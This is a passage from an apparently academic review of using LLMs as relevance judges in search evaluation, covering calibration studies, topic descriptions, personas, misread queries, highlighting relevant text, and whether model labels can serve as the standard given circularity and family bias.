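LLMs are also often overconfident when they judge things other than relevance. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The table gives the ECE of five of these models for each way of obtaining confidence.

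| Judge | Accuracy, stated-number prompt | ECE, stated number | ECE, ten repeats | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Repeating the question helped DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but made the other four look more overconfident, presumably because they kept giving the same wrong answers. Repetition therefore can't safely replace asking a model how sure it is. The study's largest errors deserve some caution because a few judges did far worse than the 50% expected from guessing, including Mistral-Nemo, which was right only 20% of the time.

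A judge's internal activations may contain better information than its answers. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes, which convert a weighted sum of a model's activations into a probability. They recorded the activations at the last token of the judge's response and fitted the weights to predict whether its verdict was correct.

On questions with objective answers, the probe for Llama 70B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.025, compared with 0.131 for stated confidence and about 0.2 for repeated answers. On JudgeBench, which wasn't part of the training data, the figures were 0.077, 0.145 and 0.22 to 0.24. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark, the probes' confidence estimates were too low. Their ECE for Llama 8B was 0.145, compared with 0.038 for stated confidence.

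The probes improved calibration much more than discrimination. For Llama 70B on JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC was 0.58, almost the same as for stated confidence, while the token-probability measure's was 0.51, barely better than chance. Across seven judges, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. A researcher can use a well-calibrated probe to estimate how many verdicts are wrong, even if the probe is poor at identifying which ones.

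Probes also require a set of verdicts known to be right or wrong and access to the model's activations, which most commercial models don't provide. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) also reports limitations in methods that use internal representations.

The best recent models do considerably better, at least on quiz questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were solvable puzzles or calculations, some asked for a particular word in a famous book, and some were unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both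 scored 0.103, while five models did worse than random guessing, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst at 0.367.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so LLMs are not inevitably overconfident. Within each model family, the larger model had the better Brier score. This appears to conflict with Chen and colleagues' findings, but the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and their models were older.

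Overconfidence also depends on task difficulty. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. This may partly explain the large gaps in four-grade relevance judging, where the small models matched the human grade less than half the time.

These numbers can't simply be applied to search, because calibration depends on the task as well as the model, as Afrin and Shihab stress. A judge's ECE on mathematics problems is a poor guide to its ECE on web passages. A better model can work out the one correct answer to a quiz question, but the correct grade for a passage depends partly on what the searcher wanted and where an assessor drew the line between a 1 and a 2. A model can't recover that information by reasoning if it isn't in the prompt.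 The good results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview justify testing recent models on relevance judgments, but they aren't yet enough to trust the models' confidence on that task.

### When the human label is doubtful

In all the figures for relevance judging, a label counts as wrong if it differs from one assessor's label. Some of these "errors" are surely defensible, since trained people often disagree about the same document.

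Suppose that 60% of trained assessors would give a passage a 1 and 40% would give it a 2. The best guess is 1, and the right confidence that the next assessor will agree is 0.60. If the recorded grade happens to be 2, the evaluation will count the 1 as a mistake, although most assessors would have chosen it. A judge that gives the 1 a confidence of 0.98 is overconfident whichever grade was recorded. Disagreement among assessors limits how confident any judge should be of matching one, so it doesn't excuse high confidence.

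Ordinary disagreement among assessors is far too low to explain Qwen's overconfidence on the 2019 passages. Qwen's grades differ from the human grades on 57.3% of these passages, but its confidence would be justified only if at most 2.4% of its grades were wrong. For that to be true, the model would have to be right and the assessors wrong on about 55% of the passages.

Disagreement between Qwen and Gemma also shows that at least one of them was overconfident, whatever the correct grades are. Qwen's average grade in 2019 was 0.28 lower than Gemma's on the same passages. Two grades can differ by at most 3, so the models must have disagreed on at least 9% of the passages. If both had been as accurate as they were confident, they would have disagreed on less than 5%.

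Human labels limit what can be concluded about discrimination. If many of the judge's answers marked wrong are reasonable, its confidence in them need not be lower, and its AUROC will understate how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Several independent human labels for each passage would help separate clear mistakes from matters of opinion.

The human labels in these studies record a grade but not how sure the assessor was, so nobody can compute an ECE or an HMR for the assessors and compare it with the models'. A passage that an assessor graded 1 after long hesitation counts the same as one that was obviously a 1.

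Michael and colleagues note that people are generally overconfident too, but that doesn't show how trained assessors would do on passages they grade for a living. The human comparison in *ConfidenceBench* is a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right with a Brier score of 0.105, almost as good as the best models. One person's results can't show whether human assessors are better or worse calibrated than LLM judges.

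## How well judges understand the information need and the document

Critics of LLM judges often say the models lack context, which can mean three things. The prompt may leave out what the searcher wanted. The model may draw conclusions that an assessor reading the same passage would reject. Or it may miss the part of a long document that answers the query.

Each complaint could mean that the judge lacked information or that it lacked ability. In the Hubble example, the assessor's note ruled out documents about the telescope's faults and repairs. If a model accepts such a document when it sees only the query but rejects it after also seeing the note, the prompt lacked information, and adding the note fixes the error. If the model still accepts the document, it lacks the ability to apply the note, and a longer prompt won't help. A wrong grade based on the query alone fits either explanation,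 so the most useful experiments change what the judge receives and keep the documents the same.

### Adding a description of the need

A traditional TREC topic has three parts. The title is a short query, the description says what the searcher has in mind, and the narrative often sets out which documents count as relevant and which don't. UMBRELA and many other LLM judges receive only the query.

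In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) tested how much adding a description and narrative to a query affects LLM judgments. The queries of the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning Tracks came from Bing's logs without either, so the researchers had LLMs write both. Four open models (gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-30B) then graded the passages with and without these additions.

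| What the judges received | Graded 1 or higher, 2019 | Graded 1 or higher, 2020 | Agreement among the judges, 2019 | Agreement among the judges, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 71% | 63% | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Query and description | 66% | 58% | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Query and narrative | 60% | 52% | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| All three parts | 60% | 51% | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Human assessors | 44% | 32% | – | – |

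Giving the models the full topic closed about 40% of the gap between them and the assessors, and most of that improvement came from the narrative. The agreement figures are Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges. They show only that the four models agreed more with each other, which would also happen if all four started making the same mistakes.

A description helps even when a model has made it up, and one likely reason is consistency. A pointwise judge grades each passage in a separate call, so it may interpret an ambiguous query differently from one passage to the next. Keller and colleagues note that a bare query leaves a model more room for interpretation. A written topic fixes one reading for all the passages, even if it isn't the reading the assessor had in mind.

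The comparison with human grades shows the limits of this. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b.

| What gpt-oss-120b received | Kappa with assessors, 2019 | Kappa with assessors, 2020 | Graded 2 or 3, 2019 | Graded 2 or 3, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 0.41 | 0.39 | 29% | 21% |
| Topic an LLM wrote from the query | 0.37 | 0.40 | 11% | 11% |
| Topic an LLM wrote from the query and two judged passages | 0.46 | 0.45 | 18% | 15% |
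| Human assessors | – | – | 27% | 15% |

A topic written from the query alone lowered kappa in 2019 and barely changed it in 2020. It also made the judge too strict about the best passages. In 2019, gpt-oss-120b gave a 2 or 3 to 29% of the passages when it saw only the query, close to the assessors' 27%, but to only 11% with the invented topic. The average distance from the human grade still fell in both years, from 0.67 to 0.58 in 2019 and from 0.61 to 0.48 in 2020, because the judge gave more zeros to passages that deserved them. Inventing a topic therefore makes a judge stricter, with good and bad effects, but does not recover what the searcher wanted.

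Kappa rose in both years when the LLM writing the topic also saw one passage that the assessors had judged relevant and one they had judged non-relevant. These passages carry information about how the assessor read the query, as do labelled examples placed directly in a judge's prompt. Keller and colleagues tried up to five passages of each kind and found that most of the improvement came from the first two or three.

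Robust04, the 2004 TREC collection with the Hubble topic, allows a more direct test because people wrote its descriptions and narratives. On a three-grade scale, gpt-oss-120b reached a kappa of 0.56 with the original topics but only 0.31 with topics an LLM had written from the title alone. Letting the LLM also draw on judged documents raised this to 0.44 at best. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-Next, which reached 0.60 with the original topics and 0.56 with LLM-written ones that drew on judged documents.

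The gap between 0.56 and 0.31 is the best evidence that judges perform worse when they lack information. The model and documents stayed the same, and only the description of the information need changed. This is not quite a comparison with a bare query, though, because an invented narrative can mislead a judge in ways that a three-word title can't.

The narrative was also the hardest part to reconstruct. Keller and colleagues asked models to fill in missing parts of the Robust04 topics and scored the results from 0 to 1 by their overlap in word sequences with the originals. Descriptions written from the title scored 0.28, and narratives only 0.14. We would expect this if the narrative contains choices that the title doesn't determine. For example, the title *hubble telescope achievements* doesn't specify whether a successful repair counts as an achievement.

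Better topics can also make a test collection fairer to new systems. To test this, Keller and colleagues removed the passages that only one team's runs had found, ranked all the systems again, and compared the new ranking with the original, using a version of tau that gives more weight to the top places. Full topics raised tau from 0.58 to 0.62 in 2019 and from 0.68 to 0.73 in 2020 for nDCG over the first 1,000 results. They made almost no difference for nDCG@10.

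### Giving the judge a persona

A researcher can also give the model a persona to judge as. Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, added "You are acting as" and a persona before the UMBRELA prompt. They did this to test how much the grades depend on the assessor's point of view, not to improve the grades.

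The study used five roles. Two were the same for every query: a professional search-quality rater and an assessor who values evidence and credible sources. The other three were an assessor whose profile matched the query, an expert in the query's field, and an "orthogonal" assessor whose profile was as unrelated to the query as possible. A program chose these three by text similarity from a collection of short character sketches and a collection of professional skill lists. For the query *should teachers notify parents about state testing?*, the sketches described a single parent campaigning for education reform, a sociology professor, and a designer of nightclub interiors.

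Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues compared these eight personas with plain UMBRELA on 54 queries from the 2020 Deep Learning Track and 86 from TREC 2024. The table shows how much each persona changed a model's agreement with the human grades, in points of quadratic weighted kappa, and how many places a system moved in the ranking on average.

| Model | Change in kappa, 2020 | Change in kappa, 2024 | Places moved, 2020 | Places moved, 2024 |
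|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.080 to −0.043 | −0.116 to −0.072 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.012 to +0.013 | −0.007 to +0.005 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.051 to +0.037 | −0.015 to +0.008 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.163 to −0.102 | −0.079 to −0.047 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −0.024 to +0.039 | −0.014 to 0.000 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.193 to +0.023 | −0.173 to −0.008 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

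The largest improvement in the table, 0.039 for Qwen-2.5-72B, came from an orthogonal persona, which is a list of skills unrelated to the query. Such a list contains no information about the searcher's need, so the persona probably just changed how strictly the model graded. The same kind of persona lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score by 0.193.

For the larger models, the changes mostly moved labels by one grade and left the ranking of systems largely unchanged. With GPT-4o, tau against the human ranking in 2020 was between 0.87 and 0.95 for the eight personas, compared with 0.94 for plain UMBRELA. Llama-3.1-8B was far less stable: its tau fell from 0.90 without a persona to between 0.63 and 0.85 with one, and one system moved 32 places. Since the query and documents stayed the same, a judge whose ranking changes this much because of a sentence about the assessor has a problem with ability.

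GPT-4o's losses in 2024 should be interpreted with some caution. The 86 queries match the total that assessors judged in the three arrangements involving people, and for 59 of those queries the assessors worked with UMBRELA's filter or saw its labels. Human grades that started from GPT-4o's output will favour plain UMBRELA over any variation on it. But GPT-4o also did worse with every persona in 2020, when the assessors had no help from a model. All the judges in this experiment received summaries of about 80 tokens instead of the passages, so no persona could have helped them notice a detail that the summary left out.

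### Would a person with only the query do better?

On the Deep Learning Tracks, neither the assessors nor the four open models had a written description or narrative to go with each query. The assessors graded 44% of the 2019 passages 1 or higher, while the models graded 71% of them 1 or higher, so the missing information can't explain the whole difference.

This doesn't prove that the assessors understood the searchers better, because their reading of the query became the answer key. If the person who typed *do goldfish grow* wanted to know what size of tank to buy, the assessor and the model may both have misunderstood, but only the model would be marked wrong. Unlike the models, the assessors also read a couple of hundred passages for one query, which gave them a chance to learn the subject and settle on a single reading.

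A fair test would give the query alone to a second person and to the model, then compare their judgments with the searcher's own. The closest evidence comes from Bing, where Thomas and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched real searchers' judgments better than Microsoft's employees did. That result counts against the idea that a person will always understand a stranger's query better than a model.

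Another approach is to check whether a model's grade falls within the range of human readings. On the Brazilian court documents, where auditors also worked from bare queries, Fernandes and colleagues looked at 225 pairs on which the auditors differed by one grade. Every model matched at least one auditor on at least 73% of them. This is weak evidence that the models chose one of two reasonable readings, because the test is very easy. On a scale from 0 to 2, any two neighbouring grades include the middle one, so a judge that always answered "partially relevant" would score 100%, and one that picked grades at random would score 67%.

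A more basic objection is that relevance exists only in the mind of the person searching. Faggioli and colleagues include it in their case against LLM judgments, writing that only the user reading the results can tell which ones are useful. Theories of relevance partly support this. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) cites earlier work that distinguishes relevance to a topic from relevance to what a person already knows, to the task they are doing and to how they feel. A judge that receives a query and a passage can assess relevance to the topic, but has to guess the other kinds.

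*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) takes a more moderate view of what human assessors contribute. Soboroff, who works at NIST, describes an assessor's judgment as a prediction that they would include the document in a report on the topic, though they never write the report. The prediction is well informed because the assessor has read the document and often made up the information need. But it is also personal, and someone else with the same need would judge differently.

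A searcher's state of mind also changes during a search. After one clear answer to *do goldfish grow*, a second passage with the same answer is of little use. Test collections ignore this change, whether people or models make the labels. Soboroff notes that the Cranfield paradigm assumes, for simplicity, that information needs stay fixed and that one document's relevance doesn't depend on any other document. The change is therefore a good reason to study real searchers, though it gives little reason to prefer hired assessors to models.

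Hired assessors often don't know what the searcher had in mind. The TREC 2024 queries came from Bing's logs, and none of the assessors had typed them, so their situation was much closer to GPT-4o's than to the searcher's. The objection that LLMs don't know the searcher's intent therefore applies to human assessors too when the queries come from a search log. It is stronger for Robust04, at least for the 49 new topics, because the assessors who wrote those topics also judged the documents and knew things about the need that the narrative leaves out.

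### Misread queries and doubtful inferences

Some errors occur even when the query contains everything the judge needs. Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, looked for such errors in labels from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Llama 3.1. They grouped the query-passage pairs of the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning Tracks by similarity of meaning. For each query, they measured how much a model's agreement with the assessors varied between groups. Large variation suggests that the model has trouble with a particular kind of passage rather than making scattered mistakes.

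Many of the ten worst queries from each year asked for definitions, concerned a policy or had several possible meanings. The models often read queries too literally. For queries about the cost of altering a wedding dress or installing a wind turbine, they tended to accept only passages that gave a figure, while assessors also accepted passages that described the work and its context. For *axon terminals*, which are the ends of nerve fibres, the models sometimes accepted passages about terminals in finance.

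The clearest case of missing ability is the query *nonconformity in earth science*. In geology, a nonconformity is a kind of gap between layers of rock. Assessors accepted passages about geology, but the models rejected them. Mohtadi and Demartini attribute this to the models reading the word as social opposition. The query names the field, so the models shouldn't have needed a longer description.

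The query *Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation* is harder to classify. The models rejected passages about Medicare's coverage of CPAP and BiPAP machines, which help people breathe through a mask, while the assessors accepted them. A narrative could have settled whether such machines count, so the prompt may have lacked information. Researchers developed these explanations by reading the disagreements afterwards, on queries they chose because agreement was so uneven. The explanations show what kinds of error occur, but not how often.

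Upadhyay and colleagues examined disagreements from TREC 2024 in the same way. Four of their cases, all judged by GPT-4o, are especially informative.

| Query | Passage | GPT-4o | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *what change did marius make in the roman empire* | A series of clues that describe Marius without naming him | 3 | 0 |
| *what steps should individuals take to dispose of their electronic devices?* | How to recycle batteries and light bulbs | 3 | 0 |
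| *what society issues did goth rock address* | A text that mentions goth in passing | 1 | 3 |
| *why are cancer rates higher on the east coast* | Cancer rates in people of Ashkenazi Jewish heritage | 0 | 3 |

One of the clues about Marius says that he came from the lower class of Romans and "rose to become commander of the army". Upadhyay and colleagues think that GPT-4o correctly worked out who this was, so it had the information and ability it needed. The disagreement is about whether a correct inference is enough to make the passage relevant. A searcher who doesn't already know about Marius couldn't connect the clues to the query, so the passage would be of little use to them. On that reading, the assessor was right to give it a 0. But the assessor may also have failed to recognize Marius, which would make the 0 a human error.

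How relevant the battery passage is depends on what the searcher meant by "electronic devices". Without a description of the need to clarify this, the query led to two different readings. Even so, both grades are hard to defend under NIST's definitions, because advice on recycling batteries is related to the query but not devoted to it. A grade of 1 would have suited a reader who was unsure.

In the goth rock example, the assessor saw a connection that GPT-4o missed. The passage contained the evidence, so the model's ability was at fault. But a passage that mentions goth only in passing is hardly devoted to the query, and a grade of 2 fits NIST's definitions better. The assessor may have made the right inference but graded the passage too high.

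In the cancer case, Upadhyay and colleagues agreed with the model. They took "east coast" to mean the US East Coast, while the passage described Ashkenazi heritage as Eastern European. The most likely explanation is human error, perhaps from reading quickly and matching "east" with "Eastern". They acknowledge that the assessor may have interpreted the query differently. For instance, the assessor could have reasoned that an inherited risk in one group helps explain cancer rates where many of its members live. That would be a longer inference than any they attribute to GPT-4o. Nobody can check these explanations, because neither the assessor nor the model gave a reason.

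Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o draws unwarranted inferences more often than it misses valid ones, but they don't count the cases. The closest figures come from the queries where assessors saw and corrected the model's grades. The assessors lowered 182 passages from 3 to 2 and only four from 3 to 0, and they raised 75 from 1 to 3. Complete reversals like those over Marius and the batteries were rare among these passages, although assessors who can see a grade may hesitate to overturn it. Most corrections of a 3 lowered it by only one grade, which suggests a different standard more than a failure of understanding.

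### Finding the relevant part of a document

A grade doesn't show which part of a document the judge relied on, but the INEX assessors' highlights make it possible to examine this. Saha and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini to mark only the relevant text in the 4,858 relevant articles of the 2009 collection and the 5,471 of the 2010 collection. The models received each query's description and narrative, so a lack of information about the information need can't explain much of their failure. The prompt also contained six example articles with the human highlights.

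Precision is the share of the model's highlighted text that the assessor also highlighted, and recall is the share of the assessor's highlighted text that the model also highlighted. Suppose the assessor highlights 2,000 characters of an article and the model highlights 5,000, including 1,500 of the assessor's. Precision is 1,500/5,000, or 30%, and recall is 1,500/2,000, or 75%. The table gives precision and then recall, averaged over all articles, for three sets of worked examples.

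| Articles used as examples | Llama-3.1-8B, 2009 | Llama-3.1-8B, 2010 | GPT-4.1-mini, 2009 | GPT-4.1-mini, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 56%, 67% | 52%, 65% | 62%, 72% | 61%, 75% |
| Medium length | 51%, 61% | 46%, 60% | 61%, 67% | 61%, 70% |
| Long | 52%, 71% | 47%, 70% | 58%, 81% | 53%, 84% |

The assessor had left out about half of the text that Llama highlighted and 38% to 47% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini highlighted. The models still missed 16% to 40% of the relevant text.

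High recall can be misleading, because a model that highlights an entire article has a recall of 100%. With the long examples, Llama highlighted more than half of the article in 81% of cases in 2009 and 70% in 2010. GPT-4.1-mini, with the same examples, highlighted more than the assessor in 72% of the 2010 articles. With the very short examples, it highlighted less text, and its precision rose while its recall fell. The examples changed how much it highlighted, as a prompt can change how strictly a judge grades.

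GPT-4.1-mini also made the opposite mistake, sometimes answering that it had found no relevant information, although all of the articles contained relevant text. In the 2009 collection this happened for 19, 173 or 340 articles, depending on the examples. The highest figure is only 7% of the articles, but each of these answers would be a completely wrong judgment if it were used to decide the label.

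Precision was lower when only a small part of a long article was relevant. Saha and colleagues compare this to finding a needle in a haystack, but some of the effect is arithmetic. A model that highlighted text at random would have a precision equal to the relevant share of the article, so its precision would be 50% if half the article was relevant and 5% if only a twentieth was. Showing that models are worse at finding short passages would require comparing their precision with this baseline for each article.

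Judges were also less precise when the relevant text was in several separate places. About 31% of the relevant articles in 2009 and 38% in 2010 had more than one highlighted passage. On the 2009 articles, with the long examples, Llama's precision fell from 55% when the relevant text was in one piece to 47% when it was scattered, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 62% to 50%. A judge that finds one relevant paragraph and marks everything around it would produce this pattern.

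One INEX query asked for images of sunflowers painted by Vincent van Gogh, and its narrative required an actual image. The models received only text, so even with the full topic they could find mentions of the paintings but couldn't check whether an article showed one. GPT-4.1-mini's best precision on this query was 50%, and Llama's was 25%.

These figures have no human baseline. Saha and colleagues say that only limited information exists about how much INEX assessors agreed. Two people who agree on the key sentence of an article may still disagree about how much of the paragraph around it to highlight, so some of the low precision is probably ordinary disagreement. Both models are small, and their results may not apply to the frontier models of late 2026.

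The highlights still show why a correct label isn't proof of understanding. A yes-or-no judgment of a long article can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose an article on goldfish has one paragraph about how fast they grow and ten about bowls, feeding and breeds. A judge that calls it relevant to *do goldfish grow* because of the paragraph on bowls gets the label right. If an editor deletes the paragraph on growth, the correct label becomes non-relevant, but the judge will still call the article relevant. This fault affects the error rate only when the judge is given articles that lack the answer.

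Llama's labels fit this description. The model accepted over 90% of the relevant INEX articles but also about 70% of the highly ranked non-relevant ones, so its acceptance of an article is weak evidence that it found the relevant part. The link between highlights and labels is indirect, however, because Saha and colleagues obtained the labels with a separate prompt that didn't ask for highlights. A model may highlight the wrong paragraph but rely on the right one when labeling, or the reverse. A more direct test would delete the text that the assessors highlighted and ask for the label again, since a judge that had relied on that text should change its answer.

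## Whether a model's judgment can serve as the standard

Better models may remove many of the errors described so far. Several researchers still think people should supply the relevance labels, because the labels are the standard for scoring search systems, and a model's labels make a poor standard however well it judges. Supporters of LLM labels reply that human labels have serious faults too.

### The argument against replacement

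The argument comes from several papers and has four premises.

1. An evaluation should measure how useful a system is to people. Faggioli and colleagues make this their main objection to LLM labels, in the words "LLMs are not people".
2. Judging relevance and ranking documents are the same task. Soboroff argues this at length, and Clarke and Dietz agree.
3. No system can score higher than the answer key, so a key written by a model caps measurable quality at that model's ability. This is also Soboroff's point.
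4. A model used as the standard favours systems that resemble it. Faggioli and colleagues call this problem circularity, and Clarke and Dietz tried to demonstrate it.

The premise about usefulness states what evaluation is for, and no experiment could refute it. Clarke and Dietz conclude from it that only a person carrying out an information task can provide a gold standard. But that would also rule out NIST's 2024 assessors, who judged strangers' queries. The premise is a good reason to check labels against what people need, but it doesn't show that a hired assessor predicts those needs better than a model does, which is an empirical question.

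Soboroff argues that ranking and judging are the same task, because a search system and an assessor both predict which documents are relevant. Anyone who believed that a model was a good assessor would therefore use it as the search system. Faggioli and colleagues consider two replies but admit that both are weak. The judge might be too expensive to run on every search, but it could still reorder the top few results. It might also have facts that the ranking model lacks, but a search system could collect any facts that a judge can collect automatically.

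Soboroff accepts that a model's labels can be a useful standard if the model was trained on human judgments for the test queries, because those judgments give it more information than the systems it measures have.

The success of re-rankers as judges supports the view that judging and ranking are the same task. If they are, a better judge should also rank better, but *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* reports an apparent exception. On the 2019, 2020 and 2021 Deep Learning Tracks, the 7-billion-parameter Rank1 agreed with the assessors more often than the smallest monoT5 did, yet ranked passages worse in all three years. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that many of Rank1's results had no human grade and therefore counted as irrelevant. In 2021, assessors had graded only 76% of its top ten results, against 96% for monoT5.

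### The ceiling and shared mistakes

Soboroff proves that the ceiling exists. Measures like nDCG give their highest score to a ranking that follows the answer key exactly. A system gets no credit for finding a relevant passage missing from the key, and it loses points for correcting one of the key's mistakes.

This holds for any answer key, including a human one, as Soboroff says. A second assessor's judgments, scored as a run, would get less than 1. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*. They had eight retrieval researchers regrade passages from the 2019 Deep Learning Track, with two new annotators for each query, and treated the annotators as search systems. They estimated the practical ceiling at an nDCG@10 of about 0.81. The best rankers already reach 0.78 to 0.80, so almost no further progress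 can be measured with the official human labels.

The ceiling is therefore an objection to LLM labels in particular only if human performance is the right goal and a model's performance is not, which depends on how useful each goal is.

The ceiling also matters less for comparing systems than it seems to. Suppose half of the candidate passages for some queries are relevant, and a judge gives the wrong yes-or-no label to a random 20% of all the candidates. The table shows average results for three invented systems that each return ten passages.

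| System | Relevant passages returned | Passages the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| X makes no mistakes | 10 | 8.0 |
| Y makes mistakes unrelated to the judge's | 9 | 7.4 |
| Z returns only passages that the judge accepts | 8 | 10.0 |

X and Y are both better at finding relevant passages than the judge is, and the judge still ranks them in the right order. It badly misjudges only Z, the worst of the three, which gets a perfect score because it makes all the same mistakes as the judge. An imperfect judge can evaluate systems that are better than it is, provided their mistakes are independent of its own. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether real LLM judges and real search systems share mistakes, which researchers can test.

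In 2001, Soboroff saw an early version of the problem in an experiment that labelled random documents from TREC's pools as relevant. The resulting scores made the best systems look like the worst. Two other researchers later explained why. In the TREC-8 collection, an average of 11 systems had retrieved each relevant document, compared with three for each non-relevant one. Random labels rewarded systems for retrieving the same documents as other systems and penalized the best systems for finding documents that the others had missed.

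### Systems that use the judge's labels

A run that a Waterloo team built from LLM judgments placed fifth under UMBRELA's labels but 28th under the assessors', which is the most direct evidence of circularity. The team didn't use UMBRELA's own labels to build the run, so keeping a judge's prompt secret would give little protection against such runs.

One run proves that this can happen but not that it usually will. Ranking with LLM judgments can produce a real improvement. The same team also submitted a run that used an LLM judge to reorder the track's baseline results, and it rose from ninth to fourth on the assessors' labels and from seventh to third on UMBRELA's.

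Clarke and Dietz then simulated everybody doing this by reordering all the TREC 2024 runs by UMBRELA's labels. They scored the new runs with the same labels and with the assessors'. The reordering consistently improved the runs' scores on the assessors' labels, but the two sets of labels now produced less similar rankings of the runs. Tau among the top 60 fell to 0.63, from 0.85 for the original runs. For the reordered runs, it was 0.44 among the top 20, 0.38 among the top ten, and −0.40 among the top five.

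The last figure is less alarming than it looks because it covers only five systems. A tau of −0.40 means that seven of their ten pairs were reversed, and a random order would reverse at least seven about a quarter of the time. Among the top 20, where agreement was already weak, tau fell only from 0.51 to 0.44.

Some of the fall also has nothing to do with circularity, because runs that all end with the same reordering step really do become more alike, and any two sets of labels are less likely to agree on small differences. One could separate the two effects by reordering the runs with a different model's labels and measuring how much of the fall remains. Clarke and Dietz don't report such a control.

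Their result on the scores is much harder to dismiss. Twelve of the reordered runs scored above 0.95, close to perfect, on UMBRELA's labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 on the assessors' labels. A run in UMBRELA's order can lose points on UMBRELA's labels only by failing to retrieve passages that UMBRELA graded highly, so its score doesn't measure whether the order is good.

The simulation is an extreme case, since real systems rarely have access to the exact labels used to score them. Clarke and Dietz expect real evaluations to drift towards it as developers build LLM judges into their systems. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The decline hasn't shown up yet at TREC, where agreement among the top 20 was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but the judges and the grading scheme also changed.

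### Do LLM judges favour LLM rankers?

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, looked for favouritism toward systems not built to exploit a judge. For each query in the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning Tracks, they took the top 100 passages from BM25 and reordered them. Seven of the orderings came from LLM rankers. Others were based on the assessors' grades, including a "perfect" ordering and several that degraded it by swapping passages from the top and bottom. Gemini models then graded the results with UMBRELA's prompt. The table gives some of the nDCG@10 scores.

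| Ordering | Human labels, 2019 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2019 | Human labels, 2020 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, unchanged | 0.506 | 0.712 | 0.483 | 0.719 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 | 0.696 | 0.899 |
| FLAN-UL2, comparing pairs | 0.734 | 0.928 | 0.718 | 0.917 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 | 0.699 | 0.933 |
| Perfect order by human grade | 0.892 | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.824 |
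| Perfect order, first and last exchanged | 0.803 | 0.836 | 0.764 | 0.776 |

The perfect ordering scored far above every LLM ranker on the human labels, but Gemini 1.5 Pro rated all seven LLM rankers above it in both years. Two other Gemini judges did much the same, apart from a few near ties in 2019.

Random errors by Gemini would have lowered the perfect ordering's score but left it in first place, like system X above. The LLM judges and LLM rankers must therefore rate relevance in some shared way that differs from the assessors'. Balog and colleagues call this a bias, and it may well be one. But the "perfect" ordering is based on one assessor's grades, and Parry and colleagues' ceiling of 0.81 suggests that other people would often have chosen a different order. When the models agree with each other but not with that assessor, the assessor will sometimes be wrong. A second set of human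 labels would help show how often this happens.

The figures don't support Faggioli and colleagues' suggestion that LLM judges might penalize traditional methods like BM25. Gemini 1.5 Pro raised BM25's score by 0.21 in 2019 and 0.24 in 2020, at least as much as it raised those of the three LLM rankers in the table (though scores close to 1 have less room to rise). In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, UMBRELA scored BM25 about right, and judges made from monoT5 and RankLLaMA overestimated it.

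There is better evidence that judges favour rankers from their own model family. On the 2020 human labels, the Gemini ranker scored slightly but not significantly lower than FLAN-UL2. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the Gemini ranker came first, and the difference was significant. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* found the same pattern across three model families, with every judge tending to score its own rankings highest and those of related models next. The 7-billion-parameter RankLLaMA scored its own ranking highest and the 13-billion-parameter version's second, and the larger model did the reverse. The preference for related models is more informative than a judge's preference for its own ranking, which is almost guaranteed because the same scores produce both the ranking and the judgments. Models of different sizes in the same family don't produce identical scores.

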